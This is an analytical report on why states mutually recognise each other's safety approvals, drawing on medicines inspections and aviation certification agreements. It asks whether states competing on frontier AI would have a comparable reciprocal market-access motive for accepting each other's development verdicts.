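# Reciprocal market access as the motive for mutual recognition of safety approvals, and whether AI rivals have a comparable one

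## What does it mean to accept another country's safety verdict?

Governments check the safety of aircraft, medicines and many other products, whether imported or made at home, before they allow anyone to sell them. A company that exports to several countries can therefore face much the same inspection several times. Under mutual recognition, two states each accept the other's safety verdict as if it were their own, within an agreed scope. A safety verdict is an official finding that a product, factory or project meets a safety requirement. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements across all industries. For medicines, the US National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) lists 14, most of which cover little beyond factory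 inspections and the official release of batches.

One Chinese factory's record illustrates what can happen when no such agreement is in operation. Dongying Tiandong Pharmaceutical processes crude heparin, the raw material for a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited the plant from 12 to 16 October 2015. About eight weeks later, on 9 December, inspectors from the French medicines agency arrived to do the same job for the European Union. *FDA Warning Letters and EU Non-Compliance Reports after Inspections of API Plants* compares their findings, which overlap considerably. Both teams faulted how the plant vetted suppliers and handled test results outside the permitted range. Both also found problems with its tests for DNA from cattle and other ruminants, which should not be present in pig heparin. The French agency's measures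 included withdrawing the plant's certificate and recommending a recall that took national supplies into account. The FDA said it would withhold approval of medicines that listed the plant as a supplier until the company corrected the defects.

Each visit was a good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspection, which checks that a medicine factory makes its products consistently and to the required quality. The French visit was also a case of duplicate testing, in which a second authority repeats a test, inspection or review that another has already done. Had France accepted the FDA's report, its inspectors could have skipped the visit and its agency could perhaps have acted some weeks sooner. The FDA might also have gained from accepting the French findings, which became public in February 2016, because it did not send its warning letter until November. The second visit may still have been useful,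 because the French inspectors recorded that someone had manipulated the DNA results, which is not in the comparison's short list of what the FDA found.

Two authorities sometimes reach different verdicts on the same factory. The FDA inspected a plant of FACTA Farmaceutici, an Italian maker of sterile drugs, from 11 to 19 January 2016, according to its *Warning Letter 320-17-17* (2017). Its inspectors found that the company had reported only passing tests where the original data showed failures, according to Fierce Pharma's *Italian sterile drugmaker Facta Farmaceutici slammed in FDA warning letter* (2017). Yet the Italian regulator renewed the plant's certificate at the same time, if *FDA and EU differ on cGMP standards at the same facilities*, an article on the trade website PharmaCompass, is correct. The article lists ten plants that one side failed and the other passed, with up to eleven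 months between the two verdicts. PharmaCompass chose these plants because the verdicts differed, so the list doesn't show how common such disagreements are. But it does show that a regulator that relies on another's inspections risks accepting a plant its own inspectors might have failed.

### Recognition, reliance and validation

Suppose the FDA had received the Italian certificate before it inspected the plant. Under recognition, it would have accepted the certificate without its own inspection. The National Academies, following the World Health Organization (WHO), define recognition as accepting another authority's decision "as its own decision". Under reliance, the FDA would have weighed the Italian inspectors' report with whatever else it knew and reached its own decision, possibly the opposite one. According to WHO's 2020 consultation draft, *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making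 for medical products*, recognition removes the need for further assessment and usually requires binding legal provisions. A regulator can often practise reliance without a special law.

Usage is looser than these definitions. WHO itself treats recognition as a special, more formal kind of reliance, and IMDRF (2026), the international forum of medical-device regulators, likewise counts mutual recognition among several "reliance mechanisms". The narrower sense of reliance is worth keeping, because only recognition spares the second authority the work of deciding. Reliance can leave a lot of that work in place. For the approval of a new medicine, WHO sketches four approaches that demand progressively more of the relying regulator:

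- confirming that the product is the same one the other authority assessed;
- checking that the other authority's conclusions hold for local patients, diseases and climate;
- reviewing the underlying data in abridged form, with the other authority's report at hand;
- assessing the product jointly with the other authority.

WHO also advises regulators not to rely on a decision that was itself based entirely on another regulator's decision. Otherwise, country after country could adopt a single assessment, right or wrong, without anyone examining the product again.

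An agreement's name is a poor guide to whether it provides for recognition or reliance. In *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), the FDA says it will recognise inspections by European authorities that it has found capable. It does not send its own people to repeat those inspections, and it uses the reports to help determine whether a factory makes good drugs. But the FDA still decides how to respond to the findings, and its penalty may differ from the European authority's. By WHO's definitions, this is recognition of the inspection and reliance for everything that follows from it.

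Aviation has an intermediate form of acceptance called validation. After one country's authority certifies an aircraft design from its own territory, the importing country's authority carries out a limited review of the design rather than repeating the whole certification.

Recognition can also be unilateral, meaning that one state accepts another's verdict and gets no acceptance in return. The National Academies recommend that regulators with few resources consider it, and there are many such regulators. By a WHO estimate, about 100 of its 194 member states lack an agency that can meet even the basic requirements of medicines regulation. Unilateral recognition saves a regulator work immediately, but it doesn't help its country's exporters, because no foreign authority has promised to accept the verdicts they obtain at home.

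### Whose rules apply, and who checks

Trade law offers two older ways of dealing with safety rules that differ between countries. Under national treatment, the importing country (the "host" in the legal literature) may hold foreign goods to its own rules, as long as it treats them no worse than domestic goods. Under harmonisation, countries replace their separate rules with a common one. Neither approach settles who checks that goods comply, so under national treatment the host still does it. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, mutual recognition agreements arose because a ban on discrimination does little to reduce the cost of proving compliance again in every market.

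Harmonisation can fall short in the same way. The FDA describes American and European manufacturing standards as essentially harmonised, yet before their agreement took effect the two sides sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even when it had a good record. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) explains why. States can choose anything between full harmonisation and full recognition for the content of rules, but they have only two options for enforcement unless there is a world enforcement agency, which Nicolaidis and Shaffer think unlikely. The host country either checks for itself or accepts a check done in the exporting country (the home country).

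Recognition also differs in whether the host country accepts the home country's rules or only its tests. In its 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment, the European Court of Justice required Germany to accept French marketing standards. Germany had kept a French liqueur off its market in the name of consumer protection, but the court held that a label would have protected consumers well enough. Correia de Brito and colleagues find only two schemes that accept another country's rules, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. In the ordinary agreement, a body in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country gives up none of its safety objectives.

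| Arrangement | Whose rules apply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| National treatment | The importing country's | The importing country |
| Harmonisation alone | A common rule | The importing country |
| Recognition of tests | The importing country's | The exporting country |
| Harmonisation with recognition of tests | A common rule | The exporting country |
| Recognition of rules | The exporting country's | The exporting country |

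When two countries accept each other's tests but have no common rule, firms save less than one might expect. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that a firm selling in both markets must still show compliance with two standards, even if a single laboratory does all the testing.

### Managed mutual recognition

Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe mutual recognition as, in effect, a transfer of regulatory authority from the host country to the home country. The National Academies, by contrast, maintain that a regulator that recognises a foreign decision keeps its sovereignty and does not "outsource" its decision making. Both descriptions are defensible, because states rarely transfer the authority outright. Kalypso Nicolaidis, a scholar of international relations, calls the usual arrangement "managed" mutual recognition. The host agrees to stop examining individual cases under certain conditions, and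 it keeps the means to reverse that decision.

The agreement between the United States and the EU on factory inspections has all the usual conditions. Its scope is limited. Human vaccines, for example, were still excluded in June 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). To build confidence before accepting each other's inspections, regulators audited each other, observed inspections and checked each other's laws. The FDA assessed every EU country's authority separately, reasoning that each has some discretion in applying the common European law. The regulators continue to monitor each other by sharing inspection reports and checking that each authority remains capable. The two sides also keep residual powers, including the right to inspect any factory in the other's territory at any time.

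Confidence building concerns institutions, which explains how recognition can survive a case like FACTA's. In its *Closeout Letter* of 25 August 2017, the FDA accepted that the company appeared to have corrected the violations. EMA records that on 1 November, less than ten weeks later, the FDA confirmed that Italy's authority was capable of inspecting medicine factories. The contradictory result at one plant evidently did not disqualify Italy's inspectorate. WHO's final guidance of 2021, quoted in *A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition*, defines recognition as the "routine acceptance" of another regulator's decisions, so a state that grants it has to expect some verdicts that it would not have reached itself.

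### Approval to sell and permission to develop

Accepting another country's safety verdict takes years of audits and negotiation, so there must be a motive for it. The most obvious is reciprocal market access, in which each side's producers may sell in the other's market on the strength of their home approval. Correia de Brito and colleagues similarly describe the purpose of a mutual recognition agreement as easing access to both markets by ending duplicate tests and inspections. This report examines a two-part claim that builds on this explanation. The first part is that states make these agreements mainly because they save exporters and regulators repeated work. The second is that states competing over AI may have no such saving to share, in which case they would lack the motive that led aviation and medicines authorities to negotiate.

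The option of recognizing foreign approvals unilaterally gives the trade explanation some early support. Regulators who wanted only to reduce their own workload could accept foreign verdicts without asking for anything in return. Exporters are the ones who need the other country's promise to do the same, and a reciprocal treaty provides it. This inference is not conclusive, because regulators may need an agreement just to see each other's reports. For example, US law lets the FDA share trade secrets from inspections only with governments that have committed in writing to protect them. The benefits listed in the FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)* are also all regulatory: fewer duplicate inspections and more inspectors free for riskier factories. The claim that trade is the main motive therefore needs testing against the history of each industry.

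For AI, the verdict would be a development verdict, a finding that an AI project is safe enough to train or to continue, rather than approval to sell a finished product. A conditional development agreement is a proposed treaty under which states would permit advanced AI development only after it has been shown to be safe. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

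When the FDA accepts a French inspection, a French factory can sell to Americans without a second inspection. If the United States accepted China's verdict that an AI project was safe to develop, the Chinese developer would gain no American customers. The developer could continue its work in China, and the United States would have agreed to accept whatever risk that work posed to it. It is also unclear what duplicate work this would eliminate, since states do not ordinarily test each other's AI projects before they begin.

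States have long accepted most of what happens inside foreign factories without any agreement. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call this recognition by default. The United States, for example, imported Mexican goods made under laxer labour laws and Korean chips made under laxer environmental ones. When it tried to bar tuna because of how foreign fleets caught it, two trade panels ruled against the ban, though the United States later won the right, subject to conditions, to bar shrimp caught without devices that protect turtles. In both disputes it could turn away a shipment, whereas under a conditional development agreement each state would claim a say over work on the other's soil even if no product ever reached its border.

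## Who gains when duplicate testing ends, and by how much?

Suppose a state is considering a mutual recognition agreement with a partner. Its exporters would no longer pay for a second test abroad (S), its regulator would no longer spend time repeating the partner's work (R), and its buyers would get imported goods more cheaply or sooner (B). Against this, the state has to pay for confidence building (K) before it accepts any verdicts. It also has to expect some loss from the partner's mistakes that a repeat test would have caught (L). The state gains from the agreement if

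S + R + B > K + L

The table below applies this to made-up figures for one year, in millions of dollars. The state in the first column exports 40 products, and a second test costs $2 million per product, so S is $80 million. It also imports 40 products from the partner. If it stops testing these itself, an extra 0.5% are unsafe, or one product every five years, and each does $100 million of damage, so L is $20 million a year. K is one year's share of a mostly upfront cost.

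| | Exporting state | No exports | No exports, too few inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: exporters' saved tests | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| R: regulator's freed time | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| B: buyers' gain | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| K: confidence building | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| L: partner's errors | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Net gain | 75 | −5 | 15 |

R is higher in the last column because an hour of an inspector's time is worth more to a regulator with a backlog of unvisited factories.

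Of the five quantities, only S depends on what the partner accepts. A state that accepts the partner's verdicts unilaterally gains R and B and incurs K and L. The state that is short of inspectors might well do this, since it comes out $15 million ahead even if the partner doesn't reciprocate. The exporting state would lose $5 million by doing so, but it gains $75 million if the partner reciprocates, so it has a reason to negotiate a treaty.

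Exports also change how much danger a state will accept. In the example, the exporting state gains from the agreement as long as each unsafe product does less than $475 million of damage. For the state with no exports and an ordinary supply of inspectors, the limit is $75 million. The exporters' savings therefore make the limit more than six times as high. The firms that save the $80 million know what their tests cost, but the people whom an unsafe product will hurt don't yet know who they are, so the firms will probably lobby harder.

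Nicolaidis gives trade, regulatory and political rationales for mutual recognition. Under the trade rationale, S includes more than test fees. Exporters avoid delay, which is especially costly for products that go out of date quickly. They also avoid the risk that an official in the importing country will fail their product to protect a local competitor, or that foreign testers will learn their trade secrets. Where states recognise each other's rules as well as tests, a firm can make one version of its product for both markets and benefit from the larger scale.

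In her regulatory rationale, officials stop rechecking foreign products and spend the time on domestic ones. Consumers can also choose between goods made under strict rules and cheaper goods under looser ones, and competition between rulebooks may show which rules work. Only the freed time fits neatly under R. The other two benefits require countries to recognize each other's rules, which they rarely do.

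Her political rationale, which she calls the ultimate argument, is that recognition protects national sovereignty and the diversity of national traditions, though she stresses that it has limits. The account leaves out this benefit because it is hard to put a price on.

### Where the damage is large

L can outweigh everything else in the account. The OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016), a theoretical study from an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has a simpler formula for the importing country's net benefit:

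W = T − p × D

The importing country can do all the testing and certification itself, accept foreign test results but issue its own certificates, accept foreign certificates too, or take the supplier's word. Each step down this list saves exporters more money but raises the chance that an unsafe product gets a certificate. The importer has to weigh the benefit from lower trade costs against that added chance and the damage such a product does. When the damage is small, it does best to take the supplier's word. As the damage rises, it should move back up the list one step at a time, and it should do its own testing for the most damaging products.

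The value of p depends on the partner. If one country's inspectors are known to be unusually reliable, the OECD expects that others may accept their results unilaterally. Confidence building can also lower p, though it isn't always worth the money. If the exporting state in the table could halve the partner's extra failures by doubling K to $30 million, the additional audits would cost $15 million but reduce L by only $10 million. If each unsafe product did $400 million of damage instead, the same audits would cut L from $80 million to $40 million and raise the net gain from $15 million to $40 million. One would therefore expect long and expensive confidence building for dangerous products, whether exporters or safety officials are behind the agreement.

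The formula does not account for disagreement between regulators about what counts as an erroneous certificate. In Nicolaidis's example of medicines, one public may worry more about approving a harmful drug and another about withholding a useful one. A decision that is correct given the partner's tolerance for risk can then be a mistake given the importer's, and auditing will not remove the difference.

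A state can also reduce D by catching unsafe products after they reach the market. The OECD lists market surveillance, liability law and consumer information among the ways to do this, and adds that surveillance matters more when the importer does less of its own testing. Catching products at this stage works for a batch of tablets that a regulator can recall. It offers much less protection when the harm comes quickly or can't be undone, which strengthens the case for an independent check beforehand.

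### Could recognition lower the standards themselves?

The account so far has taken each country's standards as fixed. But when states recognise each other's rules, a government that relaxes its own helps its exporters, while some of the resulting harm falls on foreigners.

Costinot (2008), in *A comparative institutional analysis of agreements on product standards*, models this incentive with two identical countries, each with one firm that sells in both markets. Each firm can make a cheap version of its product that pollutes or a clean version that costs more. No single purchase causes noticeable pollution, so buyers don't pay extra for the clean version, and firms will make it only if a standard requires them to.

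Under national treatment, each government sets one standard for everything sold in its market. It requires the clean version too readily because it counts the pollution its residents suffer but ignores the foreign firm's lost profits. Under mutual recognition, each government sets the standard for its own firm wherever that firm sells. Because it counts the firm's export profits but ignores the pollution abroad, it requires the clean version too late.

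A numerical example shows the size of these errors. Suppose the clean version costs an extra 0.2 per unit, on a scale where the keenest buyer would pay 1. Costinot's equations then imply that a standard makes the two countries better off overall once the harm exceeds 0.24 per unit. Governments impose one from 0.18 under national treatment, but only from about 0.54 under mutual recognition, when the harm is more than two and a half times the cost of avoiding it.

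Costinot concludes that national treatment is better than mutual recognition when countries trade a lot in goods that harm people other than the buyer. But once the harm is severe enough, both rules lead to the same standard, because even a government that cares nothing for foreigners wants to protect its own residents from its own firm's product. This holds only because the firm sells the same version at home.

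Some of the model's assumptions fit real agreements badly. Under the model, governments have no tariffs or subsidies, which is true inside the EU but not between members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). They must also choose one rule for all goods, however harmful. Actual agreements cover named sectors, so states can recognise each other's approvals of telephones and still test explosives themselves.

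*The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) is more favourable to mutual recognition, but only where one person's purchase doesn't affect anyone else. In its model, consumers in the two countries have different tastes, and firms pay more in design costs the more their home and export versions differ. Left alone, firms strike the right balance between suiting local tastes and limiting design costs. Governments are tempted to interfere, because burdensome standards for imports encourage firms to set up in their country. National treatment doesn't stop them, since a standard can apply equally to everyone and still suit only local firms.

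Mutual recognition does stop them if each government may set several standards. Each government then sets one standard for its firms' home sales and another for their exports, and the importing country has to accept the export standard. If each country has only one standard, the result is again inefficient.

When one person's purchase affects others, as the safety features of one car affect other drivers, buyers care too little about getting the best version, and firms design for those buyers. Grossman and colleagues find that mutual recognition is then no longer efficient, even if all the harm stays in the country where people use the product. The two governments have to agree on the detailed standards themselves. The best standards in this case are somewhat more lenient for imports, because foreign firms face higher costs in adapting to them.

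Edwards (2005), in *Strategic Regulatory Bias and Mutual Recognition Agreements*, starts from a different problem, that firms with market power supply goods of too low a quality. Regulators acting alone respond by setting the highest standards that firms can bear without leaving the market, but these are still below the global optimum. After a recognition agreement, standards either stay the same or fall, depending on how demand responds. If they fall, the world is worse off than without cooperation. Costinot, by contrast, finds that standards are too high before an agreement, but in both models recognition can leave them too low.

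Nicolaidis doubts that a race to the bottom happens often, and she found little concrete evidence of one. Regulators would have to gain by relaxing their rules whenever a counterpart does, but many of them care more about safety than about a small loss of competitiveness. They would also have to act on that incentive, which is less likely when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others are doing. Any advantage would be short-lived, and a safeguard clause lets the importer suspend recognition. These are good reasons to expect restraint among regulators who watch each other closely, but they apply less well where one state can't observe the other's work.

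The models also need to be applied with caution because all three concern the recognition of rules, while the ordinary agreement covers only tests. The exporting country can't lower the importing country's rules, but its inspectors could be lenient with a doubtful exporter whose customers are all abroad. The temptation is similar to the one in Costinot's model, and L would include its cost. The OECD sees a comparable risk of moral hazard among firms and recommends that importing countries keep penalties available, including making their own procedures stricter again.

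### What exporters save

Cost data for individual firms are mostly anecdotal, but they suggest that S can be substantial. Cernat's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation* reports on a 2016 survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters. A Lithuanian maker of metal products said that certification by a body in the importing country, including shipping samples and hiring local intermediaries, cost up to 33% of the value of the exported product. A Greek frozen-yoghurt maker paid an extra €60,000 a year because no accredited body in Greece could issue the halal certificate that some markets required.

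The survey recorded more than 2,300 problems with proving conformity. Over 90% of them lay at least partly in the procedure rather than in meeting the technical standard. That is encouraging for agreements that recognise only tests, because they address procedural problems.

Much of the cost is the same however much a firm sells, so it weighs most on small exporters. In 2020 the average small or medium-sized EU exporter sold less than €1 million abroad, and the average large one more than €25 million. A bill the size of the yoghurt maker's would take over 6% of the small firm's export sales and less than 0.3% of the large firm's. For the same reason, the cost weighs more on exports to small markets. In a separate Commission survey in 2022, firms used the EU's agreements with Australia, New Zealand and Canada about as much as those with the United States and Japan, which are larger markets.

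About a third of the firms in the 2022 survey used any recognition agreement, and 80% of those named cost savings as a reason. But only about 200 of the EU's exporters replied, and firms interested in such agreements were presumably more likely to answer. Cernat argues that a third is roughly what one should expect, because the agreements' partner countries buy somewhat less than a third of EU exports.

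### What happens to trade

The most-cited econometric work is Chen and Mattoo's *Regionalism in Standards* (2008). According to Mattoo, they recorded each harmonisation measure and recognition agreement among 42 countries between 1986 and 2001 and matched it to trade in the industries it affected. They then estimated how trade between two countries changed when a measure took effect, allowing for other influences. They found recognition agreements increase trade between the members.

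Two other studies help explain why the effect may differ between firms and sectors. Baller's *Trade effects of regional standards liberalization* models firms that differ in productivity. A fixed testing cost can keep the less productive ones from exporting at all, so an agreement may raise the number of exporters as well as the sales of each. Jang's *How do mutual recognition agreements influence trade* (2018) covers 34 countries and 22 manufacturing sectors from 1995 to 2009. The size of the effect varied with the type of agreement, the time since it took effect, and the country's and industry's technology and competitiveness. Jang reasons that an agreement should have the largest effect where technical barriers had restricted trade the most, which would make any single average a poor forecast for a new sector.

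Cernat draws on Chen and Mattoo, Baller and a 2021 working paper by Prayer to conclude that agreements raise the value of exports by 15% to 40% and the probability that a firm exports a new product or enters a new market by up to 50%. The European Commission (2023) gives exporters only the upper end of the export-value range, saying that full use of the agreements can boost trade "by up to 40%".

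Even the lower end of the range calls for caution, because governments may choose sectors in which trade is already growing. The agreement is then partly a result of the growth it appears to cause. Chen and Mattoo acknowledged this problem in an early draft, which also estimated that agreements limited to the members' own goods raised trade between members about tenfold. They suggested that the affected industries had traded very little beforehand, so the increase may not have amounted to much money.

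The increase in trade can also be much larger than the gain. Suppose a sector exports $1 billion, duplicate tests cost 5% of sales, and an agreement that abolishes them raises exports by 30%. Firms and buyers save $50 million on the existing trade. A 5% cost was enough to prevent the $300 million of new sales, so the benefit from them is at most 5% of their value. The average is perhaps half that, which gives $7.5 million. The total gain is then about $57.5 million, under a fifth of the increase in trade.

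Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No double standards*, estimate that harmonised voluntary standards account for up to 13% of the growth in global trade. Their figure is for common specifications, so it can't be used as an estimate for mutual recognition. It does suggest that ending duplicate tests is only one way to lower the costs that regulatory differences impose on trade.

An agreement saves nothing until regulators apply it. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that in 2016, nearly two decades after the United States and the EU signed an agreement for six sectors, only two of its six parts worked, covering about a fifth of the trade value the two sides had expected. The researchers think governments probably overrated the benefits of such agreements at the start and didn't fully realise the costs.

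### Who loses

The clearest losers are exporters in countries outside the agreement. Their losses depend largely on its rules of origin, which determine where a product must come from to benefit. The EU's early agreements with the United States and Canada accepted tests done in a member country even on goods imported from elsewhere, but its agreement with Australia and New Zealand required such goods to go through each member's procedures separately. Chen and Mattoo found that under such restrictions, trade between members grows at the expense of imports from other countries. Their early draft estimated that those imports fell 38% in the affected industries. According to Mattoo, developing countries' exports suffered most.

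Outsiders lose in this case because their rivals have become cheaper, even though their own access is no harder than before. Without restrictive rules of origin, outsiders gain too, because a single approval opens several markets to them. Harmonisation can hurt poor countries more directly. Mattoo cites an estimate that African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe may have fallen by as much as $670 million after the EU adopted a common limit for aflatoxin, a poison from mould, that was much stricter than several members' previous limits.

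Some parties inside the agreement lose too. Producers who sell only at home face more competition from imports and save nothing on foreign tests. Laboratories in the importing country lose the business of repeating tests done abroad, and Cernat counts the added competition between testing bodies as a benefit to exporters. The gains can also be uneven between members. The OECD expects a smaller country to change its regulations more than a larger partner, since trade costs usually matter more to it and it has less bargaining power.

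### Telling a trade motive from a safety motive

S and R both rise when duplicate testing ends, so the existence of an agreement doesn't show which of them its makers wanted. Official statements don't help much either, because a government would claim both benefits whatever its main purpose was. The European Commission, for example, calls these agreements "a concrete trade policy instrument" and says in the same passage that they leave regulators able to do their work. The history of an agreement is better evidence, and the table lists what to look for.

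| Question | Sign of a trade motive | Sign of a safety motive |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it? | Exporters | Regulators who lack inspectors |
| Who negotiates it? | Trade officials | Safety regulators |
| What is its legal basis? | A trade treaty | A safety law or an arrangement between regulators |
| What does it cover? | The sectors with the most trade | The sectors where freed inspectors would prevent the most harm |
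| Which aim yields in a conflict? | Safety regulators give up checks they wanted to keep | Exporters wait, or their sector stays out |

Switzerland's agreement with the EU looks like a trade agreement on most of these counts. It took effect in 2002 as part of a package of seven agreements. SECO's *MRA Switzerland*, a page from the Swiss economics ministry, describes it as an instrument for removing technical barriers to trade. The ministry says it covers about two thirds, by value, of the two sides' trade in industrial products. *Technical barriers to trade* (2025), from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), explains that products in 20 categories need certification only once, so Swiss companies reach the EU market on the same terms as their competitors there.

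No single sign is enough, though. Trade officials may negotiate only because they have experience with treaties, and a safety agency may need a treaty before it can lawfully use foreign reports. Exporters may ask for something that regulators also want. It therefore helps to know whether the regulators would have gone ahead without the exporters. A record of unilateral recognition in the same sector would be good evidence that they would have.

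The range of products covered is also ambiguous evidence of motive. Correia de Brito and colleagues find that the agreements most often cover telecoms equipment, electronic goods and inspections of medicine factories. They attribute the first two to the need for devices to work together and to supply chains in which delay is expensive. Both reasons are commercial, and a regulator trying to prevent as many deaths as possible would be unlikely to start with telephones. But a faulty telephone usually does little harm, so a cautious regulator might start there for safety reasons. Medicine factories are more informative because the trade in medicines is large and a missed fault can kill people.

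The most revealing evidence comes from cases where the two aims conflict, because until then both groups can support the same text. Top business leaders and politicians backed the agreement between the United States and the EU, but in 2016 the parts on medicines, medical devices and electrical goods still didn't work. The trade motive evidently produced a treaty but was too weak to make regulators apply it. The regulators may have refused out of concern for safety, but an agency may also resist recognition to protect its budget, its staff or a domestic industry. Distinguishing these motives requires looking at what the regulators asked for before they would agree, and whether they kept their word once they got it.

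## Were the aviation agreements made for exporters?

Aircraft are a hard test of the trade explanation, because exporters stand to gain a great deal from recognition and a single missed fault can kill hundreds of people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reports in *Aviation Certification* (2024) that American firms sold an average of $50 billion of aviation products a year to the EU, Canada, China, Japan and Brazil from 2019 to 2021. The United States has agreements with all five. The record suggests that exporters are the main reason these agreements exist, but that safety authorities still control how much work the agreements save.

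### How an aircraft design wins approval abroad

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, each country is responsible for the safety of the aircraft on its own register. The maker of a new aircraft applies to its own country's authority for a type certificate, which establishes that the design meets that country's standards. In the United States this authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the EU it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under the airworthiness annex to the US-EU agreement, each agency acts as the certifying authority only for applicants in its own territory, so a maker can't choose whichever agency is easier.

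To sell abroad, the maker also needs the importing country's authority to approve the design. Under an agreement, the home authority forwards the application, passes on questions and defends its original findings if the importing authority disputes them. The importing authority could repeat the whole certification, but GAO found that authorities generally choose not to because the process is complex. The five agreements GAO examined offer three less demanding routes to approval, depending on the product's risk.

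| Route | Typical products | What the importing authority does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Small changes to a certified design | Treats the home approval as valid without an application or review | None needed |
| Streamlined validation | Riskier products that need no further tests and have no listed safety concern | Checks the application and issues its own approval | 15 to 45 working days in four of the five agreements |
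| Technical validation | New designs and new technology | Examines parts of the design against its own rules | None |

Acceptance is full mutual recognition. Streamlined validation comes close, because the importing authority issues a certificate but, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*, has no technical involvement. Technical validation is closer to reliance.

The maker and the home authority propose a route for the application. Four of the five agreements use lists of "safety emphasis items" to identify the designs that need technical validation. These items are features that may be hazardous or on which the two countries' rules differ significantly, and a design with even one of them needs technical validation. The importing authority then meets the maker, studies the design and reviews the rules against which the home authority certified it. Next it writes a work plan listing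 the areas it will examine itself. The plan is supposed to keep the review from becoming a second certification, but the importing authority decides the review's scope, depth and length.

### From diplomatic notes to the US-EU agreement

The United States made its older agreements, known as bilateral airworthiness agreements, by exchanging diplomatic notes. The FAA's *Bilateral Airworthiness Agreements* (1982), an advisory circular, reprints all 24 then in force and explains their purpose. The main clauses hardly varied. The importing state gave the exporting state's certification "the same validity" as one from its own authority, but it could add any requirement needed to bring the product up to its own safety level. If the authorities disagreed about what a rule meant, the interpretation of the country that had written the rule prevailed. Either side could leave on 60 days' notice.

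Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania were among the partners, so even the Cold War didn't rule out an agreement. The terms were often lopsided, according to a table, revised in 1999, in the FAA's *Regulatory Methodology Used by Other Countries*, a handbook appendix. Romania could export only gliders to the United States. New Zealand could export fixed-wing aircraft of up to 12,500 pounds, along with parts and equipment, while American makers could export civil aircraft of any size to New Zealand.

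By the late 1990s the United States was replacing these texts with bilateral aviation safety agreements. The State Department negotiates a general agreement, and the FAA and its foreign counterpart then negotiate the procedures for carrying it out. The general agreement achieves little without the procedures. *Aviation Safety* (Dillingham, 2015), GAO's testimony to a House committee, reports that the general agreement the United States and China signed in 2005 had still not taken effect in January 2015 because the procedures were unfinished.

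The US-EU Safety Agreement replaced American agreements with individual EU countries. The European Commission asked for permission to negotiate in November 2003, a little over a year after common European aviation rules took effect. It insisted that the detailed procedures become annexes to the treaty, so that they would bind both sides. The two sides concluded the agreement in 2008, and it entered into force on 1 May 2011. An American manufacturers' association welcomed the agreement, but concerns about validation procedures and EASA's fees had delayed it, according to AVweb's *U.S. And EU Aviation Industries Agree To Collaborate*.

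### Signs of a trade motive

The clearest evidence that the agreements were made for exporters is which countries got them. According to the 1982 circular, countries usually sought an agreement only if they made aircraft products and wanted to export them to the United States, and the United States did not encourage others to seek one. The FAA assessed whether an applicant country needed an agreement for its exports, to avoid making agreements that served no purpose.

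The policy was the same forty years later. The FAA's *Bilateral Agreements*, a web page last updated in 2022, states that the United States makes these agreements only with countries whose existing aircraft industries have products to export to it. Without an agreement, a foreign maker generally cannot export aircraft directly to the United States for operation under a standard airworthiness certificate. An agreement therefore opens a market that would otherwise be largely closed, and the maker gains the profit on all its sales there as well as saving the cost of a second test.

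The FAA's workload could partly explain this policy, but not why countries without an aircraft industry seldom asked for agreements. An agreement saves the FAA work only if the partner has something to export, so an agency concerned only with its engineers' time would also turn these countries down. But a small regulator that has to approve American aircraft would save a lot of effort by accepting the FAA's certificates. If it needed a treaty to do that, one would expect it to seek one.

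The European side stated its trade motive explicitly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2007) lists easier trade in goods and services first among the main objectives of its negotiating instructions. The others are to limit duplicate tests and to rely on each side's certification system. The Commission cited the EU's powers over both commercial policy and air transport as its legal authority.

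The legal basis is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Commission would have had reason to cite its commercial policy powers even if it cared mostly about safety. The EU's court had held that removing technical barriers to trade belongs to commercial policy, where the Community could act without its member states, so citing those powers put the Commission in charge of the negotiations. The stated objectives are more informative, and the treaty's preamble partly matches them. In the FAA's copy of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, the parties wanted a high level of safety worldwide and also wanted to "minimize economic burdens on the aviation industry and operators from redundant regulatory oversight".

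### What a second approval costs

American exporters still had to pay for a second review after an agreement was signed. For the 2015 testimony, GAO interviewed 15 of the roughly 288 US companies that had recently applied for foreign approvals. Twelve had difficulties with foreign authorities' fees, particularly those of EASA and the Russian authority. The FAA charges nothing for validations, but EASA charged American firms up to 95% of what it charged for certifying a similar European product from scratch. FAA officials thought that validating a design should take only about 20% of the work of certifying it. If both figures held for the same product, its maker was paying nearly five times what the work justified.

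The best-known example became the R66, a small helicopter made by the American company Robinson, which reportedly took four years to get European approval. According to press reports based on information from Robinson, EASA charged about $1 million, compared with $178,000 in Russia, about $80,000 in Canada and $2,709 in Argentina. Robinson thought the Canadian review was very similar to EASA's in team size and depth. These figures come from a company with a grievance, and GAO did not judge whether the approval had taken longer than necessary. EASA also has to fund itself mainly from fees.

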